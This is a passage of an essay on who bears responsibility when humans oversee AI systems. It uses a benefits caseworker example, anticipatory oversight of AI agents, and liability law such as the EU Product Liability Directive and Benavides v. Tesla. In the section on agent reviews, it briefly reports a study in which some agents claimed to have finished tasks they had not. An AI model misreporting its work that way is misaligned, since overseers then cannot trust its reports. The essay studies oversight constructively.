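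Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. That same person must also be able to see that others may legitimately hold her responsible for those effects. This extends the idea of tracing blame to a person's own earlier choice, such as a driver's choice to drink, by allowing blame to be traced to someone else. If someone had secretly drugged the driver's tea, for example, that person would be responsible.

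Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how a weapon could fail this condition without anyone misusing it. Its programmers know its limits but assume the commanders will handle them. The commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon because their training was poor. Nobody both understands the weapon and accepts responsibility for it. The benefits office would have the same problem if the supplier's engineers knew that 2 in 100 high scores relied on someone else's wages and expected caseworkers to catch these cases, while the caseworkers knew they would answer for errors but did not know the figure. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) attributes a similar point to Fraser and Suzor, who argue that coherent accountability requires one party to have knowledge and control at the same time.

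The tracing condition requires only one suitable person, who need not be the overseer. If the office's manager understands the error rate and accepts responsibility for it, the system may meet the condition even though the caseworker can do nothing useful. The manager would then answer for the wrong score. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that holding people legally responsible when they lack the relevant control may be "morally unfair" and hard to enforce in court.

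### Objections to the argument

The caseworker freely accepted the overseer's job, its pay and its duties, much as a pilot who accepts command of an aircraft accepts responsibility for it. She deserves blame if she neglects those duties. But agreeing to take blame doesn't make her deserve it, just as a colleague who agreed to take the blame for your mistake in return for €100 wouldn't deserve that blame.

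The objection works better as a reply to the complaint about costs. Someone who knows she may have to pay damages as part of her job, and gets a higher salary because of that risk, has less reason to complain if she has to pay. This probably isn't true of the caseworker, who may have held her job for years before the system was introduced and received no raise when it was.

**She could have refused to rely on the system.** Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven themselves provide grounds for this objection. They hold that operators should check in advance whether a system will let them do what they ought to do. For example, pilots normally defer to an aircraft's collision avoidance system in a split-second emergency. A pilot who could have checked the system beforehand but didn't may be to blame if it later prevents him from avoiding a collision. Similarly, the caseworker knew from her first day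 that she was approving scores she couldn't verify.

This objection is serious, but it supports blaming the caseworker for something smaller than the stopped payment. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that a pilot has to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and that designers should make it possible for users to check a system. The caseworker could tell that she had no wage record, but not that the matching was faulty. She should have told her manager that she was approving scores she couldn't check, and if she said nothing for a year, she deserves some blame for that.

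If she did speak up, and the manager told her to carry on or leave, her position resembles Jim's in a well-known philosophical example. A captain tells Jim to choose one prisoner to be shot, and says he will shoot them all if Jim refuses. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite Frances Kamm's view that the responsibility goes back to the captain, who created the choice. The caseworker's options are much less terrible than Jim's, and she could resign. But her resignation wouldn't have helped the claimant if another caseworker had then approved the same score.

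Suppose the caseworker who was given only the score spent the 40 seconds looking at her phone. It seems odd for her to complain that she lacked the wage record, since she wouldn't have read it.

For comparison, *In Defense of Moderation* (Goodrich, 2023) describes a lifeguard, Anne, who pulls a drowning infant out of a pool and performs standard CPR. The infant dies, but would have survived if Anne had used the procedure for infants. She doesn't know that procedure because she carelessly left her training for ten minutes to smoke, although she knew that she might miss something important.

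The caseworker's carelessness didn't change the outcome, because she would have approved the score even if she had looked at it for the full 40 seconds. The office can discipline her for using her phone, but it should treat her no more harshly than a colleague who did the same on a day when every score was right. The Uber driver can't use this defense, since an attentive driver would probably have prevented the death or made the crash less severe.

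**Luck affects all blame.** Two people drive home drunk, and a child runs in front of one of them. Many people would put more blame on the driver who hits the child, although the other driver was just as reckless. If luck can add to that driver's blame, perhaps an unlucky caseworker has no special complaint.

But both drivers did something wrong before luck affected the outcome. Luck may affect how much harm a fault does, and so perhaps how much blame it attracts, but the caseworker with the bare score committed no comparable fault. Suppose that 20 caseworkers approve bare scores at the same speed and let through about the same number of errors. If one claimant complains to a newspaper and the office dismisses the caseworker who approved that score, it treats her differently from 19 colleagues who worked the same way.

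**The people harmed need someone to answer.** The claimant deserves an answer, as Sparrow's argument about respect suggests, but the caseworker, who has only the score, can tell her only that it was high. Blaming the caseworker may make a proper answer less likely, because the office can then present the matter as closed. Still, a person who isn't to blame might owe her an answer.

### Responsibility without fault

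The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Most people would expect the driver to feel worse than a bystander, and would think less of him if he shrugged and drove on. Yet he did nothing wrong, and moral responsibility seems to require fault.

In *Strict Moral Answerability* (2024), the philosopher Maximilian Kiener turns this case into a paradox of three claims that are each plausible but can't all be true. His solution is that the driver is morally answerable for the death even though he isn't at fault. In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener applies the idea to machines and concludes that AI creates an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap.

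Kiener (2025) also thinks that people have a "normative power" to *take* responsibility. Taking responsibility would change what a person owes to others, much as giving consent changes what others may do to her. For example, a manager could announce that she takes responsibility for the benefits system, and would then owe claimants an answer that she might not have owed before.

Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed that a military commander could agree in advance to be liable to blame and punishment for whatever an autonomous weapon does. Kiener rejects their view. In *Can we Bridge AI's responsibility gap at Will?*, he holds that a person can take on only answerability in this way, and concedes that even this may have limited effect.

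This limit makes his proposal more plausible, since a person can promise to give an answer but can't make herself guilty by promising. The comparison with consent also shows when taking responsibility shouldn't count. Suppose the office's software makes the caseworker click "I take responsibility for this decision" before she can open the next file, and she will lose her job if she doesn't. We usually disregard consent given under a serious threat, and we should be just as suspicious of this click.

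Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, defend a form of answerability that applies even to people who haven't taken it on in this way. In their example, the head of a research group uses an AI agent to handle her correspondence. The agent deals with dozens of messages an hour, so she sets its rules in advance and reviews its work afterwards. Suppose the agent exposes a colleague's confidential draft in a way nobody could have foreseen. Baum and colleagues hold that she owes the colleague an answer even if her rules and reviews were faultless. They call this *strict* answerability, by analogy with strict liability in law.

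The philosopher David Shoemaker would disagree. He argues that a person is answerable for a harm only if she had a chance in that situation to respond to the reasons against what she did. If nobody could have foreseen the harm, she had no such chance. Baum and colleagues reply that she had an earlier one. Her role required her to protect confidential work, and she was already responding to the reasons against this leak when she took precautions against leaks in general.

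The reply is convincing in the case of the head of the research group, who chose to use the agent and wrote its rules. But her answerability depends on her having been able to take precautions, and if she had been unable to take any, Shoemaker's objection would still stand.

She can answer with a justification, showing that the agent did nothing wrong, or with an excuse, accepting that something went wrong but explaining why blaming her would be unfair. She might also show that the harm fell outside her role or that the agent didn't cause it. If none of these applies, she can acknowledge the harm or apologise. Baum and colleagues think she becomes open to blame only if she can neither justify nor excuse what happened.

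The claimant is entitled to demand either a justification from the caseworker, such as "You did earn those wages and didn't declare them", or an excuse, such as "The office showed me only the number". Baum and colleagues hold that such an entitlement remains even when nobody can reconstruct how the system reached its result.

### Whether answering is fairer than taking the blame

If people keep answerability separate from blame, strict answerability prevents undeserved blame. The caseworker explains that she saw only a number, and the claimant turns to the office. But people may not keep the two separate. Avery's small experiment, for example, found no measurable difference between judgements of blame and of legal liability. A manager may also treat the caseworker's explanation as a confession that she didn't check.

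She may also have trouble proving her excuse. If she can be blamed for any approval she can neither justify nor excuse, she needs evidence of what was on her screen and how long she had to decide. The office holds that evidence and may have reasons not to look for it.

Strict answerability does less to ease the burden on the caseworker. Answering takes time, and facing a claimant who can't pay the rent is unpleasant, while the office still keeps its €56,000. Baum and colleagues argue that holding one person responsible doesn't leave less responsibility for others, so the person who sets an agent's rules and the company that built it can both be fully answerable for the same harm. This rightly stops the office from using the caseworker's answer as its own excuse. In practice, though, a claimant with limited time and money may give up after questioning the first person she can reach.

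It is hard to predict how answering to claimants affects an overseer's distress. An overseer who can explain herself and apologise may feel better than one whose employer forbids her to talk to the claimant. But having to apologise every week for errors she can't prevent may deepen her sense that she is taking part in something wrong. Baum and colleagues offer no evidence about this.

An office may also have no right to hold an employee strictly answerable at all. The head of the research group chose her agent, set its rules and could stop using it. The lorry driver is less free if he works for a haulage company, but he was at least controlling the vehicle that killed the child. The caseworker who was given only a score did not choose the system and had no real control over what it did, and she runs the risk of harming claimants on the office's behalf.

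Baum and colleagues acknowledge that an employer may restrict what rules a person can set, and they leave aside cases in which an institution sets the rules. Their reasoning therefore doesn't settle the benefits office's case, but it suggests that each party should answer for the precautions it could have taken. The caseworker could have read whatever the office gave her and reported problems she noticed. Only the office could have put the wage record on her screen, and only the supplier could have corrected the matching.

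An office can fairly ask its caseworker to answer for her own part if it gives her paid time to do so and doesn't punish her for an honest excuse. Sterz and colleagues also warn that an overseer who has to file a report whenever she overrides the system may stop overriding it. If the office wants answers, it should ask for reasons as readily when the caseworker approves a score as when she refuses one. The caseworker who had 40 seconds could then say truthfully that she had no reason beyond the score, and the office would have to explain to the claimant why it had given the caseworker nothing else to go on.

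## Ways to match responsibility to control

The caseworker who has only 40 seconds and a score to judge a case by is held responsible for more than she controls. Her office could give her the means to catch errors, or lawmakers could make the office and its supplier responsible for the errors she can't catch. Giving her real control takes time and money and may not work. Shifting responsibility requires only a statute or a contract, but it doesn't by itself prevent payments from being stopped by mistake.

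### Testing oversight before relying on it

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Green reviewed 41 policy documents from around the world. None of them required an agency to test beforehand whether its staff could oversee an algorithm. Green argues that such policies fail to help and also do harm, because the promise of a human check makes a flawed tool look safe enough to adopt. He writes that if an agency doesn't trust an algorithm without frequent corrections, it should improve the algorithm or stop using it.

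The same promise lets an agency praise the algorithm and blame the staff. Austria's employment service called its algorithm objective and precise, but described it as only a "second opinion" when critics objected. In Detroit, police arrested the wrong man after a false facial recognition match, and their chief blamed sloppy investigative work. Green accepts that the investigators could have been more thorough, but the chief and the vendors had given them a tool that, by the chief's own admission, was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

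Green thinks that people usually make decisions worse when they override algorithms. In several American jurisdictions, for example, judges often rejected recommendations to release defendants, which put more people in jail. But he also cites a case in Pennsylvania where staff using a child-welfare tool overrode many of its errors, and the cardiologists described earlier spotted most of their AI assistant's fabrications. Oversight evidently works in some places and not in others, so there is good reason to test it in each.

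He proposes that an agency publish a report before it uses an algorithm, showing that the tool suits the decision and that staff can oversee it. Developers would first run quick experiments with lay people, then test the practitioners who will do the job, and the agency would keep monitoring afterwards. The public or an elected body would have to approve the report. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology.

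A convincing test has to be fairly large. Suppose the benefits office plants 20 wrong scores among ordinary files and its caseworkers catch 12. The true detection rate could plausibly be between 39 and 78 per cent. If they catch 60 of 100, the range narrows to between 50 and 69 per cent. The larger test takes more staff time, and the office could still cheat by planting obvious errors or by testing caseworkers who are rested and know they are being watched.

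The report would also help the caseworker afterwards, by naming the managers who judged the system fit for use and recording how many errors they expected her to miss. Green would reduce staff members' accountability, but not remove it, where an agency had no evidence that they could do what it asked of them.

### Regulating the human and the machine together

A regulator could go further and set rules for the overseer's whole job. Crootof and colleagues recommend this, using railways and nuclear plants as models. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses each reactor operator, sets a minimum crew for every shift, limits working hours and requires practice on simulators. After Three Mile Island, it also made plants review the design of their control rooms. American rules on train control require displays that give the driver something active to do and, as Htin points out, training in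 the limits of the automation.

Htin wants similar training wherever people oversee AI. He cites the 2021 crash of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182, whose pilots failed for several minutes to notice that the automatic throttle had malfunctioned. Under his proposal, a hospital would have to give its doctors practice in recognizing wrong AI diagnoses, and would be negligent if it didn't.

For the benefits office, a limit on daily scores would probably be the most effective rule. It would also be the most expensive. A caseworker who handles 500 scores a day could handle only 48 if she had ten minutes for each, so the office would need about ten times as many caseworkers. The office might reasonably decide to run the system on fewer claims instead.

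Reactors also change slowly, while a supplier may update its software every month. A caseworker who learnt to spot errors in the March version may miss different ones in the April version. The regulator would have to require a new test after each significant change, and it would need enough experts to judge the results for thousands of offices rather than a few dozen power plants.

### Letting the overseer contest a score

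A cheaper measure is to improve the screens that overseers use. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* describes workshops in which experts from relevant fields helped to design such screens, with the aim of keeping overseers motivated and engaged as well as effective. Workshops like these can reveal what overseers want to see, but finding out whether the new screens help them catch more errors requires a test with real ones.

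The benefits office could add a button marked "contest". If the caseworker pressed it and wrote "wages belong to someone else", the payment would continue while a named person at the supplier checked the match and replied. She would no longer have to choose between accepting a score and overruling it on her own authority. The supplier would also learn about the fault, which it never does if she clicks "refuse".

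This design fails if nobody replies, or if each challenge takes her two minutes that her manager counts against her. Mitchell and colleagues would therefore divide the work of supporting overseers between developers and employers. Developers would build in pauses to make people think at important moments, and employers would rotate staff and teach them to recognise their own fatigue.

### Setting an agent's rules in advance

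None of this helps much with an AI agent, which acts too often for anyone to approve each step. The head of the research group described earlier sets her agent's rules beforehand and reviews its work afterwards, which Baum and colleagues call *anticipatory oversight*. The rules state what the agent is for, what it may and may not do, which values it should weigh when no rule applies, and when it must stop and ask. She revises them after each review.

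Some harms become visible only in such a review. In Baum and colleagues' example, the agent declines meetings on her behalf. Each refusal makes sense alone, because the slot is taken or the request came late. But students tend to ask at short notice, so over a week the agent turns away mostly students, a pattern nobody approving the refusals one by one would have noticed.

The scheme can fail at four points, and Baum and colleagues assign responsibility for each failure to whoever could have prevented it. The examples in the table apply their categories to the research group.

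| Failure | Example | Who answers |
|---|---|---|
| Specification: the rules are incomplete or unsuitable | She forgets to say that students come first | The group head |
| Translation: the system can't take up the rules as she meant them | The software turns "students come first" into "accept every student request" | The provider |
| Compliance: the agent doesn't follow the rules | It forwards a draft that she marked confidential | The provider |
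| Inspection: nobody compares the agent's conduct with the rules | She skips the weekly review, or the logs are unreadable | The group head if she skipped it; the provider if the logs are unreadable |

This division is fairer than blaming her for everything the agent does, because she controls the rules and the review but not the software. It also requires someone to find out which failure occurred. If the agent turned away a student, the provider will blame her for writing a vague rule, and she will say that the agent didn't follow it.

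Reviews are better at finding patterns than single mistakes. If the agent takes 1,600 actions in a week, five of them harmful, and she reads 50 at random, her chance of seeing any of the five is about 15 per cent. But a count of declined meetings by type of person would immediately reveal the problem with students. She would also need to check the mail server's records, because she can't rely on the agent's own account. Baum and colleagues cite a study of working agents in which some reported finishing tasks that they hadn't finished.

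Baum and colleagues make a philosophical argument and report no experiment showing that anticipatory oversight prevents harm. They acknowledge that it demands much of the person's time and could produce tidy rules and reviews that change nothing. They think a high-risk agent that can't meet their requirements shouldn't be used until it can. Their account covers only a single person supervising her own agents. Extending it to the benefits office would take further argument, but the natural result would be to hold the manager who writes the rules responsible for them.

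### Whether good records would show who caused what

Deeper involvement may make responsibility harder to trace, and Chiodo and colleagues hold that it unavoidably does. They argue that every question whose answer matters adds a branch to the possible courses of the computation, which makes the computation harder to predict. They then treat predicting what will happen as the same as explaining what did happen.

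That inference is doubtful. Nobody can predict a chess game from its first move, but a player with the full record can often point to the move that lost it. Similarly, a log records which of the possible courses events actually took.

To be useful, the log would have to include the version of the software, the data it used, any random settings, and every question and answer. Even then, re-running the case with one answer changed works only until the system asks a question it didn't ask the first time. If the caseworker had said that the employers didn't match, the system might have asked about a second job, and the log wouldn't contain her answer because she never saw that question. Chiodo and colleagues are right that records can't settle every such case.

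But an investigator can decide whether the caseworker was to blame without knowing exactly how much each answer contributed. He needs to know what she could see when she gave each answer and whether she answered with reasonable care. A log can establish the first and provide good evidence of the second.

Chiodo and colleagues also think it relatively simple to trace the human's part when she makes a single choice at the end. It is simple to establish that she clicked "approve", but not why. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) says that a person who contests such a decision has to understand how the human used the system's recommendation. A dozen logged answers reveal more about that than one click does. Deeper involvement could therefore make responsibility easier to trace in a short, structured exchange with good records. Records of a long conversation with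 a language model may be of little use if the provider has since withdrawn the version used.

Records also have drawbacks, because they let the office watch its caseworkers closely, and the office could use the records selectively. A fair rule would give the caseworker and the claimant access to the same log the office uses.

### Immunity for the user of a self-driving car

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 moves responsibility for how some cars drive from the person inside to a company. The Act defines a "user-in-charge" as a person who sits in a self-driving car and could take control but isn't driving. While the car drives itself, she is immune from prosecution for how it drives. A company must take responsibility for the car's behaviour before the government will authorise the car, and regulators can fine that company or suspend the authorisation. Under an earlier Act, the car's insurer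 pays anyone the car injures and can then claim against the manufacturer.

The user is still responsible for things she can control, such as staying fit to drive and making sure that children wear seat belts. If the car signals her to take over, she has a set period to do so, after which she is the driver again. The Act requires this period to be long enough for her to take control. It also requires the car to cope safely if she doesn't respond. That matters because reaction times vary widely.

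The law is still untested. The government has planned to bring the scheme fully into force in the second half of 2027, and until then users don't have this immunity. Makers and insurers will bear the cost at first and will presumably pass it on through higher car prices and premiums.

The immunity wouldn't have helped Rafaela Vasquez, because it covers only cars that are safe without anyone watching, and Uber's test car needed constant watching. This limit is sensible, since a person whose job is to watch should have some reason to do it. But drivers who must supervise an almost reliable car for hours have the hardest job, and the limit leaves them fully responsible.

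### Making the supplier pay

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if the manufacturers were not careless, and it explicitly counts software as a product. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Older products remain under the 1985 rules.

An injured person still has to prove the defect, the harm and the link between them. Htin reports that if an AI system's complexity makes this excessively difficult, the court must presume the link. The Directive is slightly stricter, because the claimant must first show that the defect or the link is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption.

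Another rule in the Directive may matter more for overseers. If a defect and a third person's mistake together injure someone, the manufacturer still owes the injured person the full amount. A company whose software misread a scan therefore can't pay a patient less on the grounds that the doctor should have noticed the error. But national law may let the company recover part of the money from the doctor, and the patient can still sue her directly, although the company is the richer defendant.

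It would not help the benefits claimant, because it covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, while a stopped payment is a purely financial loss.

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people who sue over someone's fault. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and could sometimes have presumed that the fault caused the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it expected no agreement on the proposal, and withdrew it later that year. In any case, the directive was not meant to cover harm from a human decision that merely took an AI system's advice into account. The reasoning was that such harm is easy to trace to a human act, which is the same assumption that puts the caseworker at risk.

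The economic case for making suppliers pay for harm is that they can often prevent it most cheaply. Htin relies on the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's principle of the "cheapest cost avoider". In the earlier example, the benefits office could check wage records for €9 a case. If the supplier could correct the matching for €100,000, and 20 offices each used its system for 10,000 cases, the correction would cost 50 cents a case. But the supplier has little reason to spend the money if only the offices and their caseworkers pay for errors.

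### Making the employer pay

The office is already vicariously liable for its caseworker's negligence. This makes the office pay but leaves the blame on the caseworker, because the claimant usually has to prove that the caseworker was negligent before the office owes anything. The claimant's lawyer therefore has a reason to attack the caseworker even when her employer will pay.

A claim about the office's own conduct avoids this. The claimant would argue that the office was negligent in giving staff 40 seconds and a bare score, and could concede that the caseworker did her best. The office would then pay for the harm caused by its own saving. Htin's proposal would support this claim, since he would hold an organisation negligent if it put a human in the loop without designing the work around what people can do.

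An employer can also *indemnify* its staff, which means paying any damages and legal costs they incur through their work. California requires employers to do this for losses that employees suffer as a direct result of their duties. In England, the National Health Service covers negligence claims against the clinicians it employs in hospitals. An indemnity would have protected the lorry driver in *Lister v Romford Ice*.

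But money is a small part of what most overseers stand to lose. An indemnity can't keep someone out of prison or restore a licence, and it doesn't stop the office from dismissing the caseworker. To protect her job, she would need a term in her contract. For example, the office could agree not to discipline her for a missed error unless she ignored the information in front of her or most trained colleagues would have caught the error in the same conditions.

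### Dividing the fault

Sometimes the human and the company are both at fault. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed Benavides Leon and injured Angulo.

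In August 2025 a federal jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* put 67 per cent of the fault on McGee and 33 per cent on Tesla. The jury awarded compensation of $19.5 million to Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The $42.6 million in compensation is Tesla's third of a total loss of about $129 million. CBT News reports that McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs.

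The judge refused to set the verdict aside in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's page on the case, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), still listed the appeal as pending in August.

The plaintiffs argued that the car should have restricted where Autopilot could run, used a camera to check that the driver was watching, and braked for hazards outside its lane. In *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026), the Chamber and other trade groups reply that these features were not standard in 2019. They add that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features. The Chamber represents businesses that would benefit from a reversal, but the point about the accelerator is a strong reason to put most of the fault on McGee. It doesn't show that McGee was entirely at fault, because a company that sells a partly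 self-driving car can foresee that some drivers will stop watching.

The verdict shows that a court can blame an inattentive human and still hold the manufacturer to account, which no court did in the Uber case. The percentages divide only the compensation. Tesla also owes punitive damages, which bring its total to more than the whole loss.

A jury can divide fault only if it can tell that each party contributed. Chiodo and colleagues suggest that when human and machine decisions are hard to separate, courts might borrow from English asbestos law. In *Barker v Corus* (2006), workers had developed mesothelioma, a fatal cancer, after several employers exposed them to asbestos. Doctors couldn't establish which employer's asbestos had caused the disease. The House of Lords held each employer liable in proportion to how much it had added to the risk. An employer responsible for 30 per cent of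 a worker's exposure would pay 30 per cent of the damages.

Chiodo and colleagues describe the employers as jointly liable, but under the judgment each owed only its own share. If one had gone bankrupt, the worker lost that share. Parliament reversed this for mesothelioma within three months. Under the Compensation Act 2006, a victim can recover full damages from any one responsible employer, which can then seek contributions from the rest. The proportional rule still applies to some other diseases.

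Cases like the benefits one rarely need such a rule. The payment stopped because the supplier matched the wrong wages and nobody caught the error, so both causes are known. A court that used *Barker* would need a measure of risk to replace months of exposure, and there is no obvious one for a line of code and a 40-second glance. The rule also applies only to parties who breached a duty, so a caseworker who took reasonable care would owe nothing. A court should decide whether the caseworker did so before dividing liability. Between the office and the supplier, the 2006 Act is a better model, because the claimant can recover all her money from either, and they can settle their shares without her.

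### What moving responsibility could cost

A caseworker who can never be penalized may stop reading the files. This is a danger when she has the means to check the score, so an indemnity should exclude deliberate wrongdoing, and the office should still be able to discipline someone who never opens a file. When she has only the score, making her office pay for errors would do more good than threatening to penalize her.

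Manufacturers object to the expense. The Chamber calls liability for obvious driver error an "innovation tax", and argues that companies will leave out safety features if adding one exposes them to claims that they should have added more. Htin makes a similar argument against strict liability, and worries especially about developers who give their software away. The new EU Directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Htin would instead presume a developer negligent when an AI system causes unexplained harm, unless the developer can prove that it followed a recognised standard for managing risk.

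That compromise would make costs more predictable, but many such standards describe procedures rather than results. A supplier could document every required step and still attach wages to the wrong files. As for the tax, the harm costs the same whoever pays for it. If the supplier doesn't pay, the claimant or the caseworker does, and neither can spread the cost over thousands of customers. The objection is stronger for safety features that prevent more harm than they cause, because a legal system that makes them unprofitable would leave more people injured.

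### When to remove the human

For some decisions, both strategies are worse than having no overseer. Green sorts decisions by how much individual judgement they need and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If a decision needs little judgement and the algorithm has passed rigorous, public tests, he would let the algorithm decide mostly alone, since too much human involvement could make the results worse. If the decision needs much judgement and the algorithm is untrustworthy, he would not use the algorithm. In the mixed cases, he would have people decide, with an algorithm's help only if research shows that it improves their decisions.

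Emergency braking is a good candidate for automation. In Volvo's simulations of the Uber crash, Volvo's own braking system usually avoided hitting Elaine Herzberg, and nobody could have approved the braking in time. Requiring a person's approval would have made the car more dangerous and made that person responsible for a death.

The benefits system is not trustworthy enough to stop payments on its own, but it could continue them without anyone's approval when the score is low. Mistakes in these decisions would cost the office money rather than leave a claimant unable to pay the rent, and caseworkers would have more time to review high scores.

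For the high scores, the office could first ask the claimant, who knows most about her own case. It could send her the wage record and ask whether she had worked at the bakery, and she would see at once that the name wasn't hers. This can go wrong when a claimant doesn't reply, as it did in Michigan, where the MIDAS system treated silence as fraud. If she didn't reply, the office would have to get a caseworker to open the file and telephone her, and keep paying her benefits until the caseworker had done so.
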